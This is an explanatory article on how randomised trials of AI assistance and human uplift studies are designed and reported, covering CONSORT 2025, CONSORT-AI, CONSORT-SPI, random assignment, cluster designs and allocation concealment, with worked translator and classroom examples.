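# Trial-style reporting for experiments on AI assistance and uplift

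## Randomised experiments on AI assistance and what a trial report must contain

In a randomised trial of AI assistance, researchers assign participants at random to have access to an AI system or not, then compare how the two groups perform. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, defines these trials as experiments that aim to measure the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome. Benchmarks, the more familiar kind of AI test, score a model's outputs on a fixed set of questions and don't involve a human user. Medicine has used random assignment for more than 75 years and has a standard, CONSORT, for what a trial report must contain, but AI trials have no equally settled standard.

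The experiments are of three kinds. Workplace trials test whether people do their jobs faster or better with AI, which matters to employers choosing tools and governments making labour policy. Education trials test whether students learn more with AI and what they can still do without it afterwards, and schools and education ministries act on the results. Trials of dangerous tasks test whether AI enables people, especially novices, to do harmful things they otherwise could not. AI developers and government safety bodies use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

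Experiments of the third kind are usually called human uplift studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk from AI, describes them as studies in which people attempt difficult tasks, such as completing a biological protocol, with and without AI assistance. Demand for these studies has grown partly because models now score close to the maximum on many benchmarks, and observing people doing laboratory work is a harder and more realistic test. Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) for help to bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, for improvement from one model version to the next. RAND's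 broad sense is the most useful, provided it also covers zero and negative changes. On this definition, a human uplift study measures how access to AI changes what people can do compared with a stated alternative.

### Why chance should decide

Suppose a firm employs 100 translators. Half are fast and finish 12 pages a day, and the other half finish 8. An AI tool adds exactly one page a day for anyone who uses it, but nobody at the firm knows this.

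At first the firm lets translators choose whether to use the tool. Fast translators like new tools, so 40 of them take it up, along with only 10 of the slow ones. The 50 users now average 12.2 pages and the 50 non-users 8.8. The 3.4-page gap is more than three times the tool's real effect, and most of it existed before the tool arrived.

Suppose the firm instead draws 50 names from a hat. Each group gets about 25 fast and 25 slow translators, the users average 11 pages and the others 10, and the gap is the correct one page. A real draw will rarely be this even, but it doesn't tend to favour either group in speed, motivation, eyesight or anything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, count this as the most important advantage of random assignment. Random assignment also lets an analyst use the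 laws of probability to calculate how large a gap chance alone would tend to produce.

Each group in a trial is called an arm. Here, the AI arm has the tool and the control arm does not. The comparator is whatever the control arm has in place of the AI under test. For these translators it is their usual way of working, but it could be web search or an older AI model, and "one page a day" would mean something different in each case.

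People do not always use or avoid AI as assigned. If 10 of the slow translators in the AI arm never open the tool, the average of that arm falls to 10.8 and the gap to 0.8 pages. This gap is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference between the arms as assigned, whether or not people complied. It is smaller than the benefit to someone who uses the tool, but the firm probably wants to know what happens if it hands out access, which is what this effect measures.

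If the analyst leaves out the ten people who never got the treatment, the remaining 40 in the AI arm average 11.5 pages, and the tool seems to add 1.5 pages when the true effect is 1. The estimate is too high because the analyst has removed slow people from one arm and kept them in the other. An analysis restricted to participants who followed the plan is called a per-protocol analysis, and Hopewell and colleagues warn that it can compromise the randomisation in this way. An intention-to-treat analysis must include everyone who was randomised and keep them in the arm to which they were assigned.

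### Effect sizes, intervals and P values

One way to judge whether one page a day is a large effect is to compare it with how much people already differ. The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically lie from the average of their group. In the example it is 2 pages, because every translator is 2 pages above or below the average of their arm, so the effect of the tool is 0.5 standard deviations. Researchers like this unit because it puts pages, minutes and exam marks on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of half a standard deviation moves an average person above about 69% of the control group. However, an effect measured this way also depends on how much people vary. In a firm whose translators were more alike, with a standard deviation of one page, the same extra page would count as a full standard deviation, and the tool would look twice as powerful.

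A second draw from the hat would have given a slightly different gap. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of effects compatible with the data. With 50 people in each arm and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the gap (its typical error from one draw to the next) is √(2²/50 + 2²/50) = 0.4 pages. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from 0.2 to 1.8 pages. If the firm ran the trial 100 times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true effect.

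The P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment made no difference. For the one-page gap it is about 0.01, meaning that if the tool had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur in about one in a hundred draws. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05. A larger P value does not show that the AI had no effect. With only 10 translators in each arm, the same one-page gap would have a confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to 2.8 pages, which includes both zero and a large benefit. Hopewell and colleagues call it a common error to read such a result as proof that two treatments are equivalent.

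There is some disagreement about whether significance tests belong in uplift studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against them. Drawing on a trial of a test protocol with volunteers, it concludes that regulators and designers face no single go/no-go decision, and that a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful to them than a yes or a no. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets a stricter threshold than usual, 0.005, for novel causal claims, and also asks for effect sizes with intervals. The argument against significance tests seems right about bare verdicts of "uplift" or "no uplift". It is weaker against intervals, because anyone who describes how the AI arm behaved differently still needs to know whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce.

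### CONSORT 2025

To check this arithmetic, a reader needs to know how many people entered each arm, what they received and how many of them the analyst counted. CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is meant to ensure that trial reports include those facts. It was first published in 1996 and revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in five medical journals at once and has a 30-item checklist and a diagram of participant flow. More than 300 people rated the proposed changes in a survey, and 30 invited experts then reviewed them at a meeting. The checklist follows a principle from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

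The items follow roughly the order of a journal article. Authors identify the study as a randomised trial, say where they registered it, and describe the intervention and comparator in enough detail for others to repeat them. They name the outcomes they chose in advance, explain how they made the random assignment, and state who knew which arm each participant was in. For every main and secondary outcome, they give the number of people analysed, the result in each arm, and the effect with its confidence interval or another measure of precision. These items are the minimum for any randomised trial. Extensions such as CONSORT-AI, for trials of medical AI systems, cover special designs and subjects.

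The 2025 revision added seven items for clinical trials. The right-hand column of the table gives the equivalent of each for an experiment on AI assistance.

| New item | What authors must now report | What it would cover in an AI trial |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Where and how others can get the de-identified data, the analysis code and other materials | Scores, chat logs, prompts, grading scripts |
| 5b | Authors' financial and other conflicts of interest | Jobs, shares or grants from the company whose model is on trial |
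| 8 | How patients or the public took part in design, conduct and reporting | The same for workers, students or teachers |
| 12b | Eligibility criteria for sites and for the people who deliver the intervention | Which schools or firms could join, and who trained the users |
| 15 | How the team defined and assessed harms | Whether anyone looked for lost skills or bad advice, and how |
| 21b, 21c | Who is in each analysis, in which arm, and how the team handled missing data | What became of people who quit or never handed in the task |
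| 24a, 24b | What each arm received in practice, and what other care participants had | The model version, how much people used it, and any other AI they turned to |

Some of these requirements already existed in the 2010 checklist, which a supplement to the *CONSORT 2025 statement* sets beside the new one. The 2010 list included, within a longer item, how and when the trial team had administered the intervention, but most authors did not report this. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 102 trials of weight-loss surgery in which only 14% reported the operation as the surgeons had carried it out. Delivery of the intervention now has its own item in the results section. The 2025 list also covers all harms, whereas the 2010 list covered "all important harms" and left authors to judge importance. Authors must now disclose any outcome or analysis they had not planned in advance. Generalisability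 no longer has a separate item and is included in the one on limitations.

The flow diagram uses boxes to show how many people were at each of four stages: enrolment, allocation, follow-up and analysis. For the translators, the top box might show 130 people assessed for eligibility, with 30 excluded because they did not qualify or declined, and 100 randomised. The chart then splits into two arms. The AI arm would show 50 people allocated, 40 who received the intervention and 10 who did not, with the reason. Below that are losses during follow-up and then the number analysed. An intention-to-treat analysis requires that last number to be 50. If it is 40, the analysis has left out the non-users, which makes the 1.5-page result less credible. The counts at the top help readers judge how far the participants resemble the people who might have taken part.

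### Bad trials and bad reports

A trial can follow CONSORT fully and still be poorly run, or be well run but poorly reported. For example, if researchers assign people by date of birth and say so, they have reported their method clearly. Readers then know to distrust the result, because staff can predict which arm each person will join. Hopewell and colleagues state that CONSORT is not an instrument for assessing quality and contains no recommendations on how to design, conduct or analyse a trial.

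When a report omits this item, readers can't tell a sound result from a worthless one. Suppose two firms run the translator trial. At the first, a computer reveals each assignment only after the person has irrevocably joined. At the second, an office manager can see the list of coming assignments and holds back slow translators until the next free place is in the control arm, which makes the result worthless. Both firms describe their assignment procedure only as "we randomly assigned participants".

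Medical reviewers often can't tell from a trial's report whether its methods were sound. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has its reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias on several points as low, high or unclear, where "unclear" means that the report gives too little information to judge. *The effect of the CONSORT statement on the amount of "unclear" Risk of Bias* (Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues, 2020) covers 6,471 such ratings of 989 trials. Reviewers chose "unclear" for 39% of all the ratings and for 61% of those on allocation concealment, which means keeping upcoming group assignments hidden from the people enrolling participants. *Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias over the last five decades?*, which covers 4,715 trials, found that 20% had a high risk of bias on allocation concealment because their method was inadequate,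 and 63% were unclear. Only about one trial in six had a low risk on this point.

When a trial report leaves a detail unclear, the omission is weak evidence of a problem. It isn't enough to condemn any one trial, but such omissions shouldn't be ignored across a whole literature. Rademaker and colleagues note that a large number of trials that gave no information about blinding had in fact blinded people. The missing information may also exist somewhere else. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) had a language model check 21,041 medical trial articles. It found a description of the allocation mechanism in only 16.1%, but it read only the main article of each trial, and some teams put such details in a separate protocol. Assuming that nothing is wrong is also risky. Hopewell and colleagues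 cite a study of cardiovascular trials in which those that reported poorly on participants' other treatments showed larger effects on average.

Developers keep changing their models, so researchers often cannot repeat an AI trial with the same model, as they could repeat a drug trial with the same drug. Once a version is no longer available, the written report may be the only evidence of what participants in the AI arm had access to.

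## Which reporting guidelines apply, and how far they are followed

CONSORT 2025 applies to any randomised trial, including trials of AI assistance. But its drafters had clinical treatments in mind, and none of its 30 items mentions model versions, prompts or undisclosed use of ChatGPT by the control group. Two extensions of the 2010 checklist are more relevant. CONSORT-AI covers AI in health care, and CONSORT-SPI covers social and psychological interventions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which contains 33 guidelines, is the fullest attempt at general rules for AI experiments on people.

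### CONSORT-AI

CONSORT-AI, published in September 2020, adds 14 items for trials of health interventions that have an AI component. Its drafters surveyed 103 people on 29 candidate items, then held a two-day meeting of 31 experts, where an item needed 80% of the vote to be included.

Under these items, authors say in the title or abstract that the intervention involves AI and what it is for. They state which version of the system they used, how they fitted it into the clinic, what skills and training its users needed, what it produced, and how people acted on the output. They also report any analysis of the system's errors, or explain why they did none, and say whether others can access the system or its code.

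Most of this also applies in an office or a classroom. For the translators, a report would state the version of the tool, whether it opened inside their usual editor, how much training they had, and whether they could send its output to a client without reading it first.

The items on "input data" don't suit experiments on AI assistance well. They suit systems that read medical scans, where authors need to report how sharp an image had to be and what they did with blurred ones. When a translator types a request into a chatbot, the request is the input, and writing a good one is part of the skill being tested. An analyst who excluded poor requests would remove weak users from the AI arm only, which is the mistake that inflated the translators' per-protocol result.

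The drafters had little evidence to work from, since their 2019 search found 316 registered trials of medical AI but published results for only seven. They discussed systems that keep learning during use but left them out because health care had no tangible examples yet. The item on versions also depends on researchers being able to find out which version they have, which they often cannot do with a commercial chatbot. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a separate 13-item specification for reporting versions, in the hope that CONSORT-AI and similar guidelines will absorb it. Researchers would name the exact model version and, where it applies, say whether the model's reasoning mode was on. The proposal was released for 60 days of public comment.

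### The extension for social and psychological interventions

CONSORT-SPI dates from 2018 and covers trials in fields such as education, social work and criminal justice. In some ways it suits AI trials in schools and offices better than CONSORT-AI does, because it covers interventions such as teaching methods, which, like chatbots, work only through what people do with them. It extends nine of the 25 items in CONSORT 2010 and adds one on the people and organisations with a stake in the trial.

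Authors describe how they expected the intervention to work, how far staff delivered it and participants took it up, and how many people they approached before random assignment. The new item covers any role the intervention's developer played in the design, conduct, analysis or reporting, and any incentives for taking part. In AI trials, readers should know whether the company behind the model helped choose the tasks and how the researchers paid participants, since someone paid by the hour has little reason to finish early with or without AI.

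CONSORT 2025 now has its own items on delivery, missing data and conflicts of interest, so it overlaps a good deal with CONSORT-SPI. CONSORT-SPI has no items about AI, so its users must work out for themselves that "delivered as planned" includes whether the model changed partway through the experiment.

### The 33 guidelines for AI experiments on people

Eight people wrote the 33 guidelines. Christopher Kelly, an independent researcher, drafted the paper. Two of the others are also independent, and the rest work at universities or the AI Standards Lab. They did the work through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors.

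Kelly and colleagues started from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 textbook on experiments, which sorts the threats to a study under four principles. Construct validity is about whether the outcome measures the ability of interest, such as writing quality, or only something easy to score, such as length. Internal validity concerns whether access to AI caused the difference between the arms, and external validity concerns which other people, tasks and settings the result applies to. Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the data are strong enough to support the claimed effect and its size. The team added a fifth principle, transparency, adapted from the Center for Open Science's guidelines for journals. It then listed established practices from software engineering, economics, health research and psychology under each principle.

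The result is part reporting standard and part design manual. Each of the 33 guidelines has labels for the research phases it applies to. Twenty-four have a reporting label, and 20 of those also have a design label. Many, including these four, combine a fact to disclose with an instruction on how to run the trial.

| Guideline | What authors should report | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|
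| 11, quality control | Every exclusion, with counts and reasons | Fix the rules for exclusion in advance; check attention and knowledge of the field |
| 12, random assignment | The software, the random seed, who made the assignments and how they hid them | With fewer than 500 people, randomise in blocks within groups of similar skill |
| 15, effort | Results with and without an adjustment for time spent | Log working time, idle time and the number of AI queries |
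| 16, blinding and grading | Which participants, staff, graders and analysts knew the assignments | Use graders who have no other role in the study; set a minimum level of agreement between them |

The other nine guidelines have no reporting label. They tell researchers to plan subgroup analyses, calculate the sample size, give both arms the same interface apart from the AI, write down how they expect the AI to work, justify the control condition, choose a single main outcome, pilot the measures, plan how to link data files, and collect baseline data before random assignment.

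Kelly and colleagues state that the 33 guidelines have not been through systematic community review, a pilot, or any test of whether following them improves research quality. The CONSORT-AI checklist, by contrast, was piloted with 34 people before publication. The 33 guidelines also refer to CONSORT 2010, although the new version had been out for a year. Authors who follow them are told to attach a completed checklist from CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI (the equivalent for trial protocols), so the guidelines supplement CONSORT rather than replace it.

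For now, the most workable report would probably combine several guidelines. It would use CONSORT 2025 as the base and add the CONSORT-AI items on version, user training and errors, and the CONSORT-SPI items on the developer's role and incentives. The 33 guidelines are most useful where the others lack detail, especially on logging who used AI and detecting its use in the control arm. The STREAM (ChemBio) standard would add little because, according to Kelly and colleagues, it explicitly excludes trials of this kind.

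### What practitioners say about their own trials

Published reports of uplift studies often give only the main results, so the people who ran the studies are a better source on what went wrong. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) approached 53 of these people and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. They found candidates through published studies and then through referrals from interviewees. Two researchers independently coded each transcript for recurring themes.

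The interviews covered 16 studies, some of them unpublished. Six were about biology or biological risk, and the others were about software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences. All but one were randomised trials that compared access to a language model with a control condition. The median number of participants was 110, with fewer than 20 in the smallest study and nearly 5,000 in the largest.

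Paskov and colleagues sorted the practitioners' difficulties into nine challenges:

- finding tasks that stand in for real behaviour
- deciding what the control arm should have
- recruiting the people the question is about
- allowing for differences in skill with AI
- keeping the model the same throughout the study
- keeping AI and its influence out of the control arm
- separating the effect of the AI from participants' expectations of it
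- documenting the study
- applying its results to later models and later years

The team also rated how specific each challenge is to language models. Only one challenge, that models change over time, got the highest rating. One interviewee in cybersecurity saw nominally the same model start refusing more requests, and could no longer access the earlier snapshot. Documentation got the lowest rating, which means that trials in other fields have the same problem and the standard remedies still largely work.

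Expert D, an interviewee, complained about model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results: "It's often very difficult to know what was actually done". Expert D could not tell whether participants had a day or a week for the task, or whether it was a multiple-choice exam or a long planning exercise.

This is one person's remark, and it doesn't establish how many model cards are deficient. Only one interviewee came from an AI company, though AI companies write the model cards. But the gaps Expert D described are basic, and any author who followed the ordinary CONSORT items on interventions and outcomes would have filled them. Developers sometimes withhold details for security reasons. That may well justify keeping a dangerous task secret, but disclosing that participants had a week to do it seems less likely to help an attacker.

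### Adherence in health

Health is the only field where researchers have measured how well reports of AI trials follow a guideline. Among 65 trials published in the first years after CONSORT-AI, the median report met 90% of the items, counting both the 14 new ones and those from CONSORT 2010. But every item counts equally, so mentioning AI in the abstract raises the score as much as naming the model. Only 20% of the reports included the version of the algorithm, 31% indicated where to find the full protocol, and 42% indicated whether others could get access to the AI or its code.

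In ten of the 65 reports, the authors stated that they had used CONSORT-AI, and these reports met a median of 96% of the items. The 41 reports that mentioned no guideline met a median of 84%. The checklist may explain part of the gap, but authors were not randomly assigned to use it, and careful authors are probably more likely to do so. The trials appeared in 52 journals, of which 28 required CONSORT 2010 and only two required CONSORT-AI.

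Trials of generative AI are closer to the experiments on workers and students, and their reports cover the items about people less well. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* applies the same 14 items to medical trials of these systems. Of the reports, 98.6% stated what the AI was for, 51.5% fully explained how its output fed into decisions, 36.5% covered the analysis of its errors, and 33.8% described how people interacted with it. Most gave only partial information on the AI's version.

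No report in that review described how the team handled poor-quality input, which suggests a problem with the item as well as with the reporting. Reviewers of the 65 earlier trials had also found this item hard to apply to some systems. They had similar trouble with error analysis in trials of AI-delivered therapy, where it isn't obvious what would count as an error. A low score on either item is therefore weaker evidence of careless reporting than a missing version number, which researchers could at least try to supply in any chatbot trial.

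### Education and work

For education, the closest thing to a measure of how far reporting guidelines are followed is an assessment of research quality. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) is a review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, whose collection held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. Over two rounds of review, 52 of them met the team's standard for strong evidence of cause and effect.

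The 97% figure overstates how many papers failed, because the collection includes descriptive studies and literature reviews, which did not set out to test cause and effect. The second round gives a fairer figure. It covered 868 papers, 201 of which were randomised trials or comparisons without random assignment. A language model screened most of these, and researchers read the 97 still under consideration and accepted 32, or about 16% of the 201.

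Walker and colleagues applied the rules of the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's programme for rating studies, so even their result is not a rate of adherence to a reporting guideline. Reviewers using those rules check, for example, whether the groups were alike at the start and whether the outcome measure is reliable. The review doesn't separate poorly designed studies from sound ones that were poorly described. Most of the papers in the collection are preprints, so no journal editor had been able to ask their authors for a checklist.

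Other critics have re-examined the experiments behind the many meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) that find AI good for learning. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes how Patrick O'Neill, a community college teacher in Indiana, audited 14 of these meta-analyses. In one of the underlying experiments, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor and AI outscored students who had no study sessions. *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a post by Ben Williamson that the National Education Policy Center republished, describes another re-examination of the studies behind two meta-analyses of ChatGPT. Most of those studies did not match the teaching in the two arms, and many described the teaching in too little detail for a reader to tell whether it or ChatGPT had produced the gains.

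That last complaint is about reporting, but neither project used CONSORT, and nobody appears to have checked education or workplace experiments on AI against it. It is unknown how many of these reports include a flow diagram or describe how the researchers concealed the assignments. Claims about what the reports typically leave out therefore have to rest on individual trials.

### The case against checklists

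Following all these lists takes a lot of work, and Kelly and colleagues concede that smaller teams may struggle with the demands of their framework. Under the guideline on sample size, researchers should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when they have no better estimate, and use the proposed 0.005 significance threshold. A trial with two equal arms then needs between about 330 and 590 people for the usual 80% chance of detecting such an effect. The median study in the interviews had 110, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations with the same threshold and chance of detection. A funder that enforced the guideline would prevent many small trials.

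But this burden comes from the design rules. Reporting items mostly cover facts that the team already has, such as the number of people recruited and the time allowed for the task. A team can also comply by admitting that it did not do something. At the lowest of Kelly and colleagues' four levels of transparency, authors only have to disclose whether they followed each open-science practice and, if so, how. "We did not register this trial" would meet that requirement. Logging every participant's AI use takes real effort, and a small team could reasonably report that it kept no logs.

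Critics can also object that checklists reward form, because authors learn to write the expected sentences and a weak trial comes to look strong. The health figures give this some support, since the reports had a median score of 90% but most failed to identify the version of the AI they had tested. Srinivasan and colleagues answer that complete reporting is necessary for rigorous research but not sufficient. Kelly and colleagues also accept this limit, writing that "a perfectly transparent study with serious validity problems transparently produces the wrong answer".

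The objection is a good reason not to add up the items and treat the total as a grade. Kelly and colleagues suggest that funders and journals use their guidelines as a rubric for review, which could easily lead to such grading. But the objection is a poor reason to leave items out. When a control group had no lessons, for example, readers need to know that so they can discount a claim that AI "improved learning".

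## How participants or tasks are assigned to AI and no-AI groups

Four items on the CONSORT 2025 checklist cover random assignment. Researchers should report who generated the random sequence and how, whether they restricted it to keep the groups similar, how they hid it until each participant was in the trial, and whether the people enrolling participants could see it. They must first decide what to assign. Drug trials usually assign patients, but AI access can be assigned to a person, a single task, a school class or a whole team at work, and each choice has its own weaknesses.

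### People, tasks, classes and teams

Assigning people rather than tasks suits most questions about learning, because someone who has learned algebra with AI can't unlearn it and then relearn it without AI. But people differ a lot, which makes the estimate less precise. Participants in the AI arm may also share its benefits with the control arm, which researchers call spillover. Suppose translators in the AI arm pass on glossaries that the tool made, and these raise their control-arm colleagues' output by 0.4 pages a day. The measured gap then shrinks from 1 page a day to 0.6. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw spillover as a particular risk in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces.

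Some teams accept the risk that control participants will see the AI material, and try to limit it. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of AI-assisted revision in English secondary schools, randomised pupils individually and set up the software so that control pupils could not open the relevant material. They could still look at a classmate's screen.

Another option is to randomise tasks. A translator with 20 documents does about ten with the tool and ten without, and the analyst compares the translator's results under the two conditions. In the imaginary firm this would remove nearly all the noise, since the whole 2-page standard deviation came from differences in speed between translators. Real translators also vary from day to day, so the gain would be smaller, but randomising tasks can still make a trial with few participants informative.

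When tasks are assigned to the groups, participants usually choose which tasks to submit. They may hold back the ones they would hate to do without AI, as some software developers did in a late-2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The result then applies only to the tasks they submit. Effects can also carry over from one task to the next. A translator who picks up a phrase from the tool on Monday can use it in a no-AI task on Tuesday, which makes the tool look less useful than it is.

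Assigning whole classes or teams limits spillover, because people who work together are all in the same arm. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, give this as the main reason for it, though they note that a method can still spread between groups through social media. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, assigned whole classes for ethical and teaching reasons, so that every student in a class had the same access to AI. Their trial covered 55 classes and 7,200 students. When several instructors taught the same course at the same university in the same term, the team generally assigned all of those classes to the same arm.

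### The design effect

Pupils in a class share a teacher and a timetable, so their marks tend to be more alike than the marks of pupils from different classes. This means that a 25th pupil from the same class adds less information than a first pupil from a new one. The intracluster correlation coefficient, or ICC, measures the resemblance as the share of the total variance in marks that lies between classes. It is 0 if the class makes no difference and 1 if everyone in a class gets the same mark. For classes of *m* pupils, Dreyhaupt and colleagues give the formula

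design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of pupils by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated pupils who would provide the same precision.

Suppose a trial has 20 classes of 25 pupils, half of the classes use AI, and the ICC is 0.15. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, so the 500 pupils provide about as much information as 109 independent pupils. If the AI classes score 0.3 standard deviations higher, treating all 500 pupils as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.48 and a P value below 0.001, which looks like a clear benefit. Allowing for the classes widens the interval to roughly −0.1 to 0.7 and raises the P value above 0.1, so the trial cannot rule out that AI had no effect.

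Adding classes helps much more than enlarging them. Doubling every class to 50 pupils raises the effective sample from 109 to 120, whereas doubling the number of classes raises it to 217. With 20 classes, the effective sample cannot exceed 133 (20 divided by 0.15), however large the classes are. It also depends heavily on the assumed ICC. The original 500 pupils give an effective sample of 227 at an ICC of 0.05, but only 71 at 0.25. Researchers often have to guess the ICC when they plan a trial, so Dreyhaupt and colleagues want every published report of a cluster trial to include the observed value.

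Unequal class sizes reduce the effective sample size a little more. *Statistical analysis of publicly funded cluster randomised controlled trials* accounts for this by replacing *m* with *m* × (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of class size divided by its average. With a CV of 0.4, the 500 pupils provide as much information as 96 individually randomised pupils. The same review found a median of 44 randomised groups in publicly funded British trials, so a trial with 20 classes would be relatively small.

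Li and colleagues recovered some precision by comparing each class with earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor. They estimated that AI raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.13. By a rough calculation, that standard error is still about three times as large as it would have been if the scores of the 9,202 students in this analysis had been independent of one another.

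The opposite mistake is to randomise individuals who work closely together and then analyse them as if they worked separately. Kelly and colleagues list this among the threats to AI trials because it makes the results look more precise than they are.

### Generating the sequence

In a random sequence, every participant has a known chance of joining each arm, and nobody can predict which arm it will be. A computer's random number generator is enough to produce one. The simplest method makes a separate draw for each participant, so the groups rarely end up exactly the planned size.

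Suppose a team uses random integers from a survey tool to split 189 people into three groups, planned at 40%, 40% and 20% of the total. The tool assigns 90, 69 and 30 people. To check whether the tool might be faulty, the team can use a chi-square test, which shows whether the split is further from the plan than chance would plausibly produce. For each group, the team squares the difference between the actual and planned numbers, then divides by the planned number.

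| Planned share | Planned number | Actual number | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75.6 | 90 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 75.6 | 69 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 37.8 | 30 | 1.61 |

The contributions add up to about 4.9. There are two degrees of freedom, since any two of the counts determine the third, and the P value is about 0.085. A survey tool that worked correctly would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 12 trials, so chance could explain it. The tool could still have a mild fault, which a test with 189 people could easily miss.

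Unequal group sizes reduce precision somewhat but don't favour any arm, whereas changing the assignment procedure partway through a trial can. If the share of people assigned to AI rises from 40 to 50% and the later recruits are slower, the AI arm ends up with too many slow people. An analyst who knows when the change happened can avoid this bias by comparing people within each period, so the report should disclose the change and its date.

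Alternation isn't random, though it gives evenly sized groups and looks fair. If the first translator gets the tool, the second doesn't and the third does, whoever enrols them always knows which group the next one will join. Hopewell and colleagues don't allow authors to call such a method random, or even "quasi-random". In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) alternated each of ten participants' tasks between AI and no AI. This method has a similar weakness if people can choose what to work on next, but it probably does less harm when nobody can change the order of the tasks. A random draw is just as easy, so there is little reason to take the risk.

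Letting participants choose their arm is worse. For the translators, it produced a gap of 3.4 pages between the arms when the effect of AI was one page. The same problem can arise in a randomised trial if, for instance, a manager lets keen employees swap into the AI arm.

Deliberate matching is a harder case. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues published a trial of AI tutoring in high-school mathematics. According to *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which re-analyses the data, an optimisation program allocated 44 classrooms to three arms so that the arms matched on observable characteristics. Both analyses treat this allocation as random. Students had at least been randomly assigned to classrooms, but the program could match the arms only on characteristics that had been measured. In six of the 13 classrooms with the plain chatbot, the teacher had no classroom in another arm,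 so it is hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's in those six.

A related method called minimisation is also accepted in medicine. A computer puts each new participant in whichever arm makes the two arms more alike. Hopewell and colleagues prefer a version with a random element, where the computer follows that rule with a probability of, say, 0.8. They ask authors to name the method and list the characteristics it balanced.

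### Stratifying on skill and prior AI use

In a small trial, a fair draw can easily produce unbalanced arms. Suppose the firm has only 20 translators, ten fast and ten slow, and randomly assigns ten to the AI arm. In about 18% of draws, one arm gets at least seven of the fast translators. With a seven-to-three split, the arms differ by 1.6 pages a day before anyone uses the tool. That gap is larger than the tool's real effect.

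The firm can prevent this by stratifying, which means sorting the translators into fast and slow lists and drawing five names from each. Hopewell and colleagues suggest some restriction of this kind for trials with fewer than about 200 people.

The obvious characteristics to stratify on are skill at the task and experience with AI. Expert L, whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed, expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but possibly a good deal in the same person six months later. If most of the experienced users ended up in one arm, the measured effect would partly reflect their experience. A team can also narrow differences in AI experience beforehand. In the laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), all participants had four hours of training with language models before random assignment. The drawback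 is that the result applies to people who have had the training.

Two characteristics with two levels each give four lists, which is manageable. With five such characteristics there are 32 lists, many with one or two people, and the method stops working. Kelly and colleagues want teams to measure skill and AI experience before assignment. Someone who has just learned that they won't get the AI may not try hard on a skills test.

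When people join one at a time, researchers usually use blocks to keep the groups about the same size. In a block of four, two people get AI and two don't, in random order. Anyone who knows the block size and has seen the first three assignments can work out the fourth. This risk is higher when everyone can see who got what, as in nearly all AI trials. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of 179 unblinded trials that linked small blocks to tampering. Varying the block size at random helps. It is better still to recruit everyone first and make all the assignments at once, because then there is no next assignment to guess. Many office and classroom trials could do this.

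### Concealment and enrolment

Allocation concealment hides the allocation sequence until assignment, and blinding hides the assignment afterwards. Blinding participants is rarely possible in AI trials because a translator, for example, will notice whether they have an AI tool. But concealment is always possible, as *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration* points out for social trials in general, so the fact that a trial was about AI doesn't justify omitting it from the report.

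It is safest to have someone outside the team, or a central computer, hold the assignment sequence and release each assignment only after the person has enrolled. In the English schools trial, an outside platform handled the randomisation to keep it separate from teachers' judgement. Medical teams without such a system use numbered, opaque envelopes, and one team lined its envelopes with aluminium foil and filmed them to make sure nobody had looked inside. Hopewell and colleagues cite several studies in which trials with poor or unclear concealment showed larger treatment effects. Yet in a review of more than 176,000 medical trials, only 19.3% of those from 2010 to 2018 reported how they concealed the sequence, up from 5.1% before 1991.

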